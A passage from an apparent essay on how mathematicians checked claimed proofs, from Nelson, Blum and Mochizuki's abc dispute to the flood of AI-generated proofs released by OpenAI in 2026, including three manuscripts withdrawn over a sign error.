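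The "proves too much" test was no use here, because Nelson was claiming that arithmetic proves false statements and could have accepted any absurd consequence as further support. His critics therefore had to find a bad step in the proof.

The step concerned Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given number. Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent theory of arithmetic has a limit, ℓ, such that the theory cannot prove of any particular number that its complexity exceeds ℓ. If it could, a program could search the theory's proofs for such a proof and print the number. If that program is shorter than ℓ, the number's complexity is below ℓ, and the theory can prove this by formalizing the program's run, which contradicts the proof the program found. The program must include a proof checker for the theory, so ℓ must be larger than the checker's length.

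Nelson could not assume that his theory was consistent, because Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. He therefore used restricted versions that allow only proofs up to a certain complexity, with the same ℓ for all of them. Tao objected that each version needs its own ℓ, because its checker has to store the cut-off and can therefore be longer than the full theory's checker. Nelson's argument used at least 2 to the power ℓ + 1 versions, too many for every cut-off to be described in ℓ or fewer binary digits. If ℓ were 10, there would be at least 2,048 cut-offs but only 2,047 strings of ten or fewer binary digits.

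Nelson first replied that nobody had defined the complexity of a theory and that he was working in a single fixed theory. Tao wrote out the version of Chaitin's theorem that Nelson needed beside the true version. Nelson then said that the proof checker for the full theory was enough. On September 29 Tao answered that this checker might find a proof of any complexity, which would yield a contradiction only if the whole theory was consistent. A restricted checker, he added, would make the program too long. Two days later Nelson wrote, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong."

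Each reply narrowed the dispute until it concerned one program, which is close to what the designers of debate hope for. This also depended on Nelson being willing to be persuaded. In his retraction, *inconsistency of P*, Nelson (2011) stated the error in one sentence and credited Tao and Daniel Tausk, who had found it independently and written to him privately. He still called the consistency of arithmetic an open problem. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that many mathematicians may find this description bewildering.

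Software had already checked 733 axioms, definitions and theorems from Nelson's book, according to *Here we go again* (2011), a post on a logic blog. Those checks did not protect against an error in the informal outline.

### Mukhtarbay Otelbaev and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. Mukhtarbay Otelbaev, an eminent mathematician from Kazakhstan, claimed to have proved that it always stays smooth, the opposite of what OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* established in 2026. Other mathematicians took his paper seriously, and New Scientist and BBC radio covered it (The Aperiodical, 2014). Readers refuted the proof within weeks, in early 2014.

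Otelbaev had rewritten the equations in an abstract form, in which *A* stands for friction within the fluid and *B* for the way the fluid carries itself along. His Theorem 6.1 covered every *A* and *B* with certain general properties, so a single pair that had those properties but violated the conclusion would refute it, even if the pair did not describe a fluid. A contributor to a Russian web forum constructed such a pair. According to a University of Warwick page on the proof, the faulty step was on page 56, where an inequality contained an extra factor that the previous line did not justify.

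Someone then translated the forum post, Stephen Montgomery-Smith tidied up the argument for an English-language site, and Tao found a simpler version of the counterexample. Otelbaev accepted the counterexample and thanked its author in a reply that another forum user passed on and the University of Warwick hosts in translation. He proposed an extra condition that he said the real equations satisfied, but Tao's version ruled out that repair too.

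In February 2014 Tao published a more general reason for doubt in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*. In the real equations, *B* moves energy around the fluid without creating or destroying any. Tao replaced *B* with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The new equation conserves energy in the same way, yet he constructed a solution that becomes infinite in finite time. A proof of smoothness that uses only the energy law and similar general properties would also apply to the averaged equation, where its conclusion is false. Readers could therefore check whether any later proof of smoothness "proves too much" by also applying to the averaged equation.

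### Norbert Blum and P≠NP

A test of this kind had existed for 29 years when Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at the University of Bonn, claimed to have proved P≠NP. He posted his 38-page paper, *A Solution of the P versus NP Problem* (Blum 2017), on August 11. He worked with circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute a function. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so showing that some problem in NP does not have them would prove P≠NP.

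Mathematicians had managed this only for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that small monotone circuits cannot detect large cliques, which are sets of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. Blum's Theorem 6 stated that if a certain refinement of Razborov's method shows that a function needs large monotone circuits, then any circuit for that function must be equally large, even one with NOT gates.

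Éva Tardos had described a function in 1988 that makes this impossible. Its value for a graph always lies between the size of the largest clique and the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. Razborov's method uses only two sorts of graph. One is a clique of *k* points with no other lines, which needs *k* colours. The other has its points divided into *k* − 1 groups, with lines between all points in different groups. Its largest clique has *k* − 1 points, and *k* − 1 colours are enough. In both cases the two numbers are equal, so Tardos's function must have that same value, and the method cannot distinguish it from the clique problem. It therefore shows that Tardos's function needs enormous monotone circuits. By Theorem 6 the function would need enormous circuits of every kind, but a polynomial-time algorithm computes it.

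Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, notes that Blum had explained why his method did not fail on another easy function, perfect matching, but had not addressed Tardos's function. By August 18, a week after the paper appeared, experts agreed that the proof was beyond repair. In a comment that day on *On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP* (2017), a post on Lipton's blog, "vloodin", the anonymous commenter from the Deolalikar discussion, traced the error to a step in the proof of Theorem 6. Another reader questioned the diagnosis but agreed three days later, after working through the step.

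The University of Bonn was slower, and its August 29 press release, *Two down, five to go* (2017), suggested that one of its scientists might have solved a Millennium Problem. Blum withdrew the paper the next day and promised an explanation. In October, in *The mistake in "A Solution of the P versus NP Problem"*, Blum (2017) noted that Tardos's function showed the proof of Theorem 6 to be wrong, and then located the mistake. Razborov's method replaces the function at each gate with a simpler one and limits how many errors each replacement can cause. Blum had first transformed the circuit to remove negated variables, and after that the limit no longer held.

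### Why these refutations were quick

Each argument depended on a few precise claims that a specialist could test without reading the rest. Connes stopped reading at page 31. Blum's new argument took up about ten pages, after a long section on earlier work. By contrast, Deolalikar's readers first had to work out what he was claiming, which took most of their collective effort.

The critics also knew where such arguments tend to fail. Before anyone had confirmed the error, a post on Lipton's blog suggested a general difficulty with Blum's approach. Suppose a circuit computes a random function *r* and a second function *s*, which is the exclusive or of *r* and the target function. Taking the exclusive or of *r* and *s* at the last gate gives the target function, but no earlier gate has any obvious connection with it. A proof that gathers information about the target function gate by gate must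 explain where this information comes from. The post called this an issue to think about but did not call it a flaw.

A counterexample like Tardos's is easy to apply once someone has found it, but readers have to know that it exists. *NOT So Powerful* (2017), a post on a computational complexity blog, says that its writer had never read Tardos's short paper before Blum's claim. The post at first misdescribed the function, until two readers corrected it.

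### When the author does not concede

An existing counterexample does not always settle the matter in public. In *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, Allender (2025) describes a paper in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* that claimed a result stronger than P≠NP. One of its authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal. The main theorem stated that for a certain problem with *n* variables, each with *d* possible values, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all *dⁿ* combinations, even if every constraint involves only two variables. More than twenty years earlier, Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for that case that takes about *d* to the power 0.8*n* steps. With ten values and fifty variables, that is roughly 10⁴⁰ steps instead of 10⁵⁰.

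Allender and Williams also identified a faulty step, where the authors assumed that every algorithm must shrink the problem one variable at a time in a particular way. The editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he found no evidence of misconduct. The authors replied that Williams's algorithm should not count because it uses too much memory, although their theorem set no limit on memory. Nelson had also resisted at first, but he answered Tao's actual objection and gave up the claim when his answers failed. The evidence against the 2025 theorem was at least as clear as the evidence against Nelson's claim, so how soon an author concedes is a poor measure of how well the checking worked.

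### The proofs nobody remembers

These four cases are well known partly because they ended quickly, which happened partly because the authors had the standing to attract experts. The Aperiodical (2017) reported that Blum's paper had passed the usual first tests for spotting a hopeless proof. Most claims get far less attention. Allender, who used to edit a journal on the theory of computation, sometimes struggled to find referees for papers on P versus NP and often reviewed them himself. That journal and two others now accept at most one such paper from an author every two years. Known counterexamples can also go unused. One of Allender's readers pointed to a 2016 book whose claimed proof of P = NP relied on a construction that the reader and colleagues had proved impossible in 2012.

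Two other papers from 2008 that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis had very different histories from Li's. Cheng (2008), *A Proof for the Riemann Hypothesis*, had gone through fifteen versions by 2021, and the repository's administrators, not its author, eventually withdrew it. *On the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2008) appeared two weeks before Li's paper and contained only three simple lemmas and a theorem. In 2020 its author believed he had repaired an error in it, then spent several days checking the paper before possibly submitting it to a journal. Every lemma was correct, but Lemma 2 did not prove quite what Lemma 3 needed, and he could not close the gap.

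## Proofs where checking took years, missed errors or never settled

László Babai's 2015 paper on comparing networks contained an error that nobody noticed for more than a year. Several readers independently questioned the same step in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but he and his critics have never agreed on whether it is flawed. More readers might have caught Babai's error sooner, but they would probably not settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, because mathematicians have known for about ten years which step to examine. The reviewers of the Kepler conjecture proof found nothing seriously wrong but still could not vouch for it.

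### The Kepler conjecture: no fatal flaw and no verdict

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that he and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley had already claimed a proof around 1990. Hales published explicit counterexamples to it, and the dispute caused bad feeling in the field for several years before it ended in Hales's favour.

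Hales and Ferguson's proof reduces infinitely many arrangements to a finite list. If a denser packing existed, some ball and its neighbours would form an unusually dense cluster, whose pattern of neighbours can be drawn as a network. One computer program lists every network such a cluster could produce. A second shows that the distances each network requires are impossible, and a third proves the many inequalities the proof uses. Hales puts the proof at 300 pages of text plus the three programs. The original calculations took about 2,000 hours on the workstations of the time, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013).

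The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. They ran a seminar on the proof and checked many of its claims, some of which took weeks. The claims they checked held up. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, the editor, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it in the future. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

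The 99 per cent was a judgement based on spot checks. Spot checks are good at showing whether an author is generally careful, but much worse at showing that a proof has no errors. Suppose a proof makes 5,000 claims and the referees check 300 at random. If one claim in a hundred is false, they have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one false claim. If only one of the 5,000 is false, they have a 94 per cent chance of missing it, and that one error may be enough to invalidate the proof.

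Adding referees would have helped only if they could have covered everything. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) attributes the difficulty to the proof's large number of inequalities with little internal structure, arranged in a complicated tree. A lemma in an ordinary proof usually connects visibly to its neighbours, so a wrong one may look odd, but a reader gets few such clues from a long list of numerical inequalities.

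The referees' confidence in the theorem turned out to be justified, since Hales and a large group of collaborators completed a formal proof in 2014. But the 2009 article lists errata in the published text, including an incomplete argument that had reached print despite years of checking by twelve referees. People found the gap when they rewrote the proof to prepare for formalizing it.

### Wiles: six referees and one persistent reader

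Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993. According to Simon Singh's 1997 book on the theorem, Barry Mazur, an editor of the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, divided the 200-page manuscript among six referees, roughly a chapter each. Nick Katz of Princeton took the third chapter and worked through it that summer in Paris with Luc Illusie.

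Katz emailed Wiles a question or two on most days, and Wiles usually resolved them by the next day. In late August, Katz was not satisfied with one answer, or with the reply to his follow-up. Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and he relied on a linked family of elements known as an Euler system to get it. He had not shown that his family had all the properties the method required. Wiles acknowledged in December that the calculation was incomplete. In September 1994, he and his former student Richard Taylor found a way around the gap by returning to an approach Wiles had abandoned, and the *Annals* published the repaired proof in 1995.

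Decomposition worked well here. The chapters followed the structure of the argument, so Katz could test the upper limit as a self-contained claim without mastering the other five parts. The division also limited the damage from the error, because Wiles's reduction of the theorem to that upper limit survived. It helped that Wiles replied within a day and that Katz could keep asking questions.

Katz had already heard this part of the argument. In the spring of 1993 Wiles taught a graduate course at Princeton partly so that Katz could check it, and by the end Katz thought it worked. But a listener at a lecture has to follow the speaker's pace and can accept a step because the next one has already begun. As a referee, Katz could refuse to go past a line until he understood it.

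According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formalization, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that one of its internal models had formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The model followed a 1995 exposition of the repaired argument.

### Babai: an error in the running time

In late 2015 Babai, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, announced a "quasipolynomial" time algorithm for the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Two networks of 20 points can be matched up in about 2.4 billion billion ways, far too many to try them all. In quasipolynomial time, the number of steps for networks of *n* points grows like *n* raised to a fixed power of log *n*, which is slightly worse than polynomial but far better than anything known before.

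His paper ran to more than 80 pages. Many experts heard him lecture on it, and a leading conference accepted a version. No one found the error until Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at Göttingen, prepared to present the result at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris in January 2017. Speakers there write a detailed account of someone else's theorem, and Helfgott had to reconstruct the argument himself.

The algorithm works by repeatedly replacing a problem with smaller ones, so its running time depends on how much smaller they get. In an invented case with 1,024 points, suppose every round doubles the number of problems. If each round also halves their size, ten rounds are enough and about a thousand problems result. If each round shrinks them by only one per cent, it takes nearly 700 rounds, and the number of problems has more than 200 digits. Babai made a subtler mistake of this kind, in a routine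 where a step in which the algorithm calls itself took longer than he had allowed for.

Babai withdrew the quasipolynomial claim on January 4, 2017. The algorithm still gave correct answers and was faster than earlier algorithms, but by less than he had claimed. Within days he replaced the slow step with a faster one, and on January 9 he announced that he had restored the original claim. Helfgott presented the corrected version at the seminar that week.

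The result would have given readers no reason to suspect an error unless they redid the estimates. The final claim was true, so it had no counterexample, and the main ideas were sound. Most readers wanted to learn those ideas, but Helfgott's task also gave him a reason to check the bookkeeping.

### Voevodsky: a counterexample without a faulty step

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two such experiences of his own in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

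In the early 1990s Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper that became part of the foundation of motivic cohomology, a theory that brings methods from topology into algebraic geometry. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing an error. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false as stated only after he lectured on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1999 and 2000, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications.

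Later work built on Voevodsky's lemma for years without reaching a contradiction, because nobody needed the part that was false. This weakens one part of De Millo and colleagues' account of how mathematicians come to trust a theorem, since they expected errors to come out as other people used it. Voevodsky's own explanation was that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

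In the other case, someone did object. In 1991 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published an 18-page proof that certain algebraic structures can describe every topological space, up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the structures could not capture some features of an ordinary sphere, so the theorem had to be false, but he could not show which step of the proof was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until autumn 2013. Other mathematicians grew wary of the theorem and avoided using it, but nobody pressed him or Kapranov about it.

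The 2010 readers of the P≠NP manuscript also had an objection before they agreed on a faulty step, but theirs persuaded people almost at once. A counterexample settles a dispute quickly only if it is much easier to check than the proof it refutes, and anyone who has taken a course in linear algebra can see that XORSAT is easy to solve. Simpson's counterexample was itself a specialised argument, so readers faced two technical papers with opposite conclusions, and Voevodsky pointed out that either could have contained the mistake. Simpson was right, but Voevodsky took fifteen years to accept it.

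### Mochizuki: agreement on where to look

The abc conjecture concerns equations *a* + *b* = *c* between positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, the product is only 30. It is rare for *c* to be larger than the product. The conjecture is that for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many of these equations have a *c* larger than the product raised to that exponent.

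Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers in 2012 that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that the papers ran to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 more pages of his earlier work. He called the new framework inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Readers found pages of definitions, followed by long theorems whose proofs were often little more than a statement that the result followed from the definitions.

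Mochizuki did respond to concrete errors. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces a note from September 2012 in which Vesselin Dimitrov, assuming two standard conjectures, constructed infinitely many counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth paper. Mochizuki acknowledged a problem that autumn and revised the theorem.

The whole proof depends on Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn got stuck there soon after the papers appeared, but he kept mostly quiet in case others had understood something he had missed. In late 2015 mathematicians met in Oxford to study the theory, and Brian Conrad of Stanford wrote afterwards that the explanations had left the audience confused. Within days three people emailed him separately to say that they had followed the papers only as far as the proof of 3.12. So by then at least three capable readers had reached the same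 doubt without any public discussion of it. In 2010, by comparison, readers had posted their main doubts within a couple of days.

Scholze stated his doubt publicly in December 2017, after a rumour that a journal had accepted the papers. In March 2018 he and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt, a specialist in Mochizuki's field, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Neither side convinced the other.

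### What the two sides disagree about

Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, reduce the step to one inequality. Let *Q* be the quantity the proof has to bound and *D* the quantity meant to bound it. In simplified form, Mochizuki claims that −*Q* is at most the average of *jD* − *j*²*Q*, where *j* runs from 1 to some limit. If the limit is 3, the average of *j* is 2 and the average of *j*² is 14/3. The inequality becomes −*Q* ≤ 2*D* − (14/3)*Q*, which rearranges to *Q* ≤ (6/11)*D*, the kind of bound the conjecture needs.

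Without the squares, the inequality would be −*Q* ≤ 2*D* − *Q*, which reduces to 0 ≤ 2*D*. That is true but places no limit on *Q*. Scholze and Stix argue that the reasoning in the paper supports only this version. The proof measures sizes in several copies of the real numbers, arranged in a circle, and each copy has its own unit. Going round the circle one way gives a different unit from going round the other way. Adjusting the units so that they agree makes the squares disappear, but if the units are left alone, the inequality compares lengths measured in different units.

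Scholze and Stix kept their objection this simple by treating many of Mochizuki's separate but identical-looking objects as a single object. They knew this was the weak point of their report and defended it at length. They wrote that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications in Kyoto and had not been able to explain why the others were wrong. They were certain that restoring all the details would not remove the problem.

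Mochizuki replies that the simplifications destroy the argument. His theory links two copies of a number system through multiplication alone. Squaring, for example, respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. Anyone who treats the two copies as the same therefore also assumes a link through addition, which Mochizuki deliberately left out. He adds in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (2018) that the report does not rigorously prove its negative claims.

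He has a point, because the report leaves room for a subtler version of the argument. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had studied the papers in depth, told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Stix had identified a way in which the argument could not work, so a correct version would have to do something subtler. But the author has to supply that version, and saying that critics have misunderstood a step doesn't prove the step. Ivan Fesenko of the University of Nottingham counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof closely and believed it. Conrad objected that they all belonged to Mochizuki's circle and that nobody else had expressed confidence in the proof, even privately.

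Neither publication nor open discussion settled the dispute over Mochizuki's proof. Yirka (2020), in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published*, reported that the papers would appear in a Kyoto journal of which Mochizuki was editor-in-chief. Other editors handled them, and they came out in 2021. *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* is an edited record of a couple of weeks of discussion on Peter Woit's blog. The discussion gave sceptics a clearer account of the problem, but Mochizuki's supporters did not change their minds.

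Joshi (2025) disagrees with both sides in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He thinks that the many distinct structures Mochizuki needs do exist, contrary to Scholze and Stix, but that Mochizuki's papers give no adequate way to produce them. He offers his own theory as a way to do so. Both Mochizuki and Scholze had dismissed earlier versions of this theory.

### Trying to settle abc with Lean

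Lean might seem ideal for settling this dispute, because someone would have to write out the reasons for the disputed step. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) describes an attempt to use it that began in the autumn of 2023 and became public in March 2026. The project's five core members include Hoshi, who joined Mochizuki in the 2018 discussions, Kedlaya, and two mathematicians who had led an earlier project to formalize a difficult theorem of Scholze's. The group seems unusually well placed to consider both sides fairly.

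Members of Project LANA got stuck at the same place. Many of them cannot see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the result before it, according to the July 2026 interim report described in ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). In particular, the papers do not clearly explain why two calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The project has not yet decided whether the proof has a gap or its members do not understand the theory deeply enough.

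Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes more firmly that LANA has found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix reported one, so the journal published an incomplete proof and its refereeing failed. In a comment on that post, Wolfgang Keller quotes passages from the report that show only partial agreement with Scholze and Stix. LANA agrees with them that the units around their circle do not match and that correcting them would ruin the inequality. But on LANA's reading, Mochizuki's argument does not go round that circle. It makes its comparison within a single copy, which requires a separate compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but that the project cannot prove.

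Mochizuki may be right that the 2018 report criticizes an argument he did not intend, but his papers still do not prove the corollary, as his critics say. A group that included one of his closest colleagues held intensive workshops for more than a year and could not write down the missing justification. On the evidence available in July 2026, the papers should not count as a proof of the abc conjecture.

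Mochizuki is also working on a formalization, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out a five-stage plan that begins with the disputed step. He regards the logic as simple and wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it in a form that nobody can misread. By April 2026 his group had skeletal code for the last part of the step but did not yet consider it ready for release. The code starts from an intermediate statement he calls "3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. Even if Lean accepts the code, it will show only that 3.12 follows from 3.11.5. The dispute will continue if the missing reason lies in getting from 3.11 to 3.11.5.

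### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

How checking went depended less on a proof's length than on whether it was divided into readable parts and had readers who knew the material. Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper was the shortest of the slow cases, but they took the longest to accept that it was wrong. Wiles's manuscript was twice as long as Deolalikar's, but each referee could tell what his chapter was supposed to establish. Mochizuki's papers also consist of numbered theorems, but few outsiders knew the mathematical language he used.

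An author's attitude affects whether readers agree about a proof more than whether they find its errors. Deolalikar never conceded, yet nearly all his readers reached the same verdict, because they shared enough background to judge the objections without him. In the abc dispute, readers are divided, and most of those who accept the proof learned the theory from Mochizuki or his associates. An outsider cannot easily tell whether these supporters understand something that others do not or share his mistake.

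The comparison covers ten famous cases, too few to show how much each factor contributes. The times also measure different things. For the refuted proofs, they run from the first public discussion to a broad consensus or a withdrawal. The slow cases need separate times for finding a problem and for settling it.

| Case | Length | Shared background | Modularity | Available counterexample | Author's response | Time to verdict |
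|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler (Hales and Ferguson) | 300 pages and three programs | Good for the text, poor for the code | Many small claims, too many to cover | None; theorem true | Began a formal proof | No certification by referees; formal proof after 16 years |
| Fermat (Wiles) | 200 pages | Strong among the referees | High; about one chapter per referee | None; theorem true | Answered daily, then repaired | Gap found in about 2 months; repaired after 15 |
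| Graph isomorphism (Babai) | Over 80 pages | Good | Fairly high | None; claim later restored | Withdrew the claim and repaired it in days | Error found after more than a year |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 18 pages | Small group of specialists | No faulty step identified in 1998 | Yes, but hard to check | Rejected it for 15 years | Objection after 7 years; Voevodsky accepted it after 22 |
| abc (Mochizuki) | Over 500 pages, plus about 500 of earlier work | Very little outside his circle | Dispute confined to one step, in unfamiliar language | None agreed for the disputed step | Rejects the objection | Public report after 6 years; no agreement after 14 |
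| P≠NP (Deolalikar) | 102 pages | Spread over several fields | Low; key terms undefined | Yes; XORSAT, easy to check | Promised fixes, never conceded | About a week |
| Riemann hypothesis (Li) | At least 31 pages | Strong | High | Not needed | Withdrew | 5 days |
| Inconsistency of arithmetic (Nelson) | Short outline and an unfinished book | Strong | Dispute narrowed to one program | Not usable | Argued, then conceded | About 4 days |
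| Navier–Stokes (Otelbaev) | At least 56 pages | Good | High; one abstract theorem | Yes; built by a reader | Accepted it, proposed a repair | Weeks |
| P≠NP (Blum) | 38 pages | Strong | High; one theorem | Yes; known since 1988 | Withdrew and explained | About a week; withdrawn after 19 days |

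## AI-generated proofs under public checking in 2026

In each of these ten cases, mathematicians had one claim to examine and a human author who could answer questions about it. During 2026, AI companies began publishing research-level proofs in much larger numbers. Outsiders judged ten attempts by OpenAI in February and one disproof in May. On October 6, they received 722 manuscripts at once.

### Ten problems with known answers

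The First Proof challenge gave checkers an unusual advantage, because they could compare an AI's proof with a specialist's. On February 5, eleven mathematicians published ten problems they had already solved, and they kept their solutions encrypted until February 14. Each problem was a lemma of the kind a professor might give a talented graduate student.

Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A confident write-up was therefore almost no guide to whether a proof was right. A nearly identical proof of the ninth turned out to exist already. A proof sketch for the first, from the organiser Martin Hairer's website, was also online, but the models could not fill in its gaps. Most of the outside submissions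 looked convincing but were nonsense, and experts began questioning several of the more credible ones almost as soon as the organisers released their answers.

OpenAI posted its ten attempts on February 14, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI stood by at least five and conceded that its attempt at problem 2, which it had thought likely to be correct, was wrong. It credited the organisers' official commentary and further community analysis. So at least one of the six proofs that OpenAI's researchers trusted most was wrong, even though they had consulted outside experts.

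Six proofs are too few to give a reliable error rate, and much stronger models followed within months. OpenAI's way of choosing submissions is relevant beyond this case, however, because for some problems its staff picked the attempt they judged best out of several. If a wrong proof looks as good as a correct one, this selection favours whichever is more persuasive, and outsiders then have a harder time checking it than they would a random attempt.

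### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four partners at that distance. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, each inner point has twelve, because a point three steps across and four up is as far away as a point five steps along a row. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than well-chosen grids. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this.

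Several mathematicians reviewed and supported the proof, according to tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years*. OpenAI had reason to consult them first, because seven months earlier its vice-president Kevin Weil had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found solutions that other people had already published.

The mathematicians also wrote up the argument themselves and added commentary. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) noted that their version was "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized", which made it hard to tell exactly what the AI had done. Harald Helfgott had found Babai's error while reconstructing a proof in much the same way. Rewriting a proof is a demanding check, but the new version can be correct even if the original contained mistakes.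 A successful rewrite is therefore better evidence for the theorem than for the model's reliability at writing proofs.

One of the commentators, Melanie Matchett Wood, objected that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. Only a reader who knows that literature can make such an objection. Similar complaints followed in August, when OpenAI released ten more results from an early version of its Astra model. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in computing, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The formalization resolved most doubts about correctness, but critics quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* still accused the company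 of research misconduct.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, which they very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

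About 42 per cent of the results came with Lean proofs, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the repository's introduction that results without Lean proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). That left roughly 420 manuscripts that someone would have to check by reading.

The manuscripts also depended on one another. One of them shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions had remained open. The paper's proof relies on two other manuscripts from the same release, so checking its 62 pages alone would not verify the theorem. Nobody had confirmed those two manuscripts when Leech and colleagues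 wrote. If each of the three had an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 86 per cent.

### One sign error, three withdrawals

The risk of such dependence became clear within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on October 7 because of a single sign error. One manuscript had +1 where its own conventions gave −1. With the correct sign, a premise needed for one of its theorems was false. The other two manuscripts used the construction that this argument was supposed to supply, so they failed too.

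Mathematicians correct sign errors all the time, and most do little harm, but one can be fatal. Suppose a proof divides by 1 + *s*, where *s* is either +1 or −1. If *s* is +1, the proof divides by 2 and continues. If *s* is −1, it divides by zero, and the rest of the proof fails.

OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised fourteen others. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that the company repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a reference. A revision therefore does not necessarily mean that a theorem was wrong. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics, and Wiles and Babai both had to make much larger ones.

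Neither 金融界 nor Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of The Verge's reporting, identifies who found the sign error. If an outside specialist spotted it within a day, that would be good evidence for public checking. If OpenAI's own staff or models found it while rechecking their work, the withdrawals show only that the company published before it finished checking.

### What three withdrawals can show

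Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, were withdrawn on the first day. All three contained the same mistake, so they represent only one independent discovery of a fatal error. The significance of that discovery depends on how many manuscripts people had read carefully by then, which nobody recorded.

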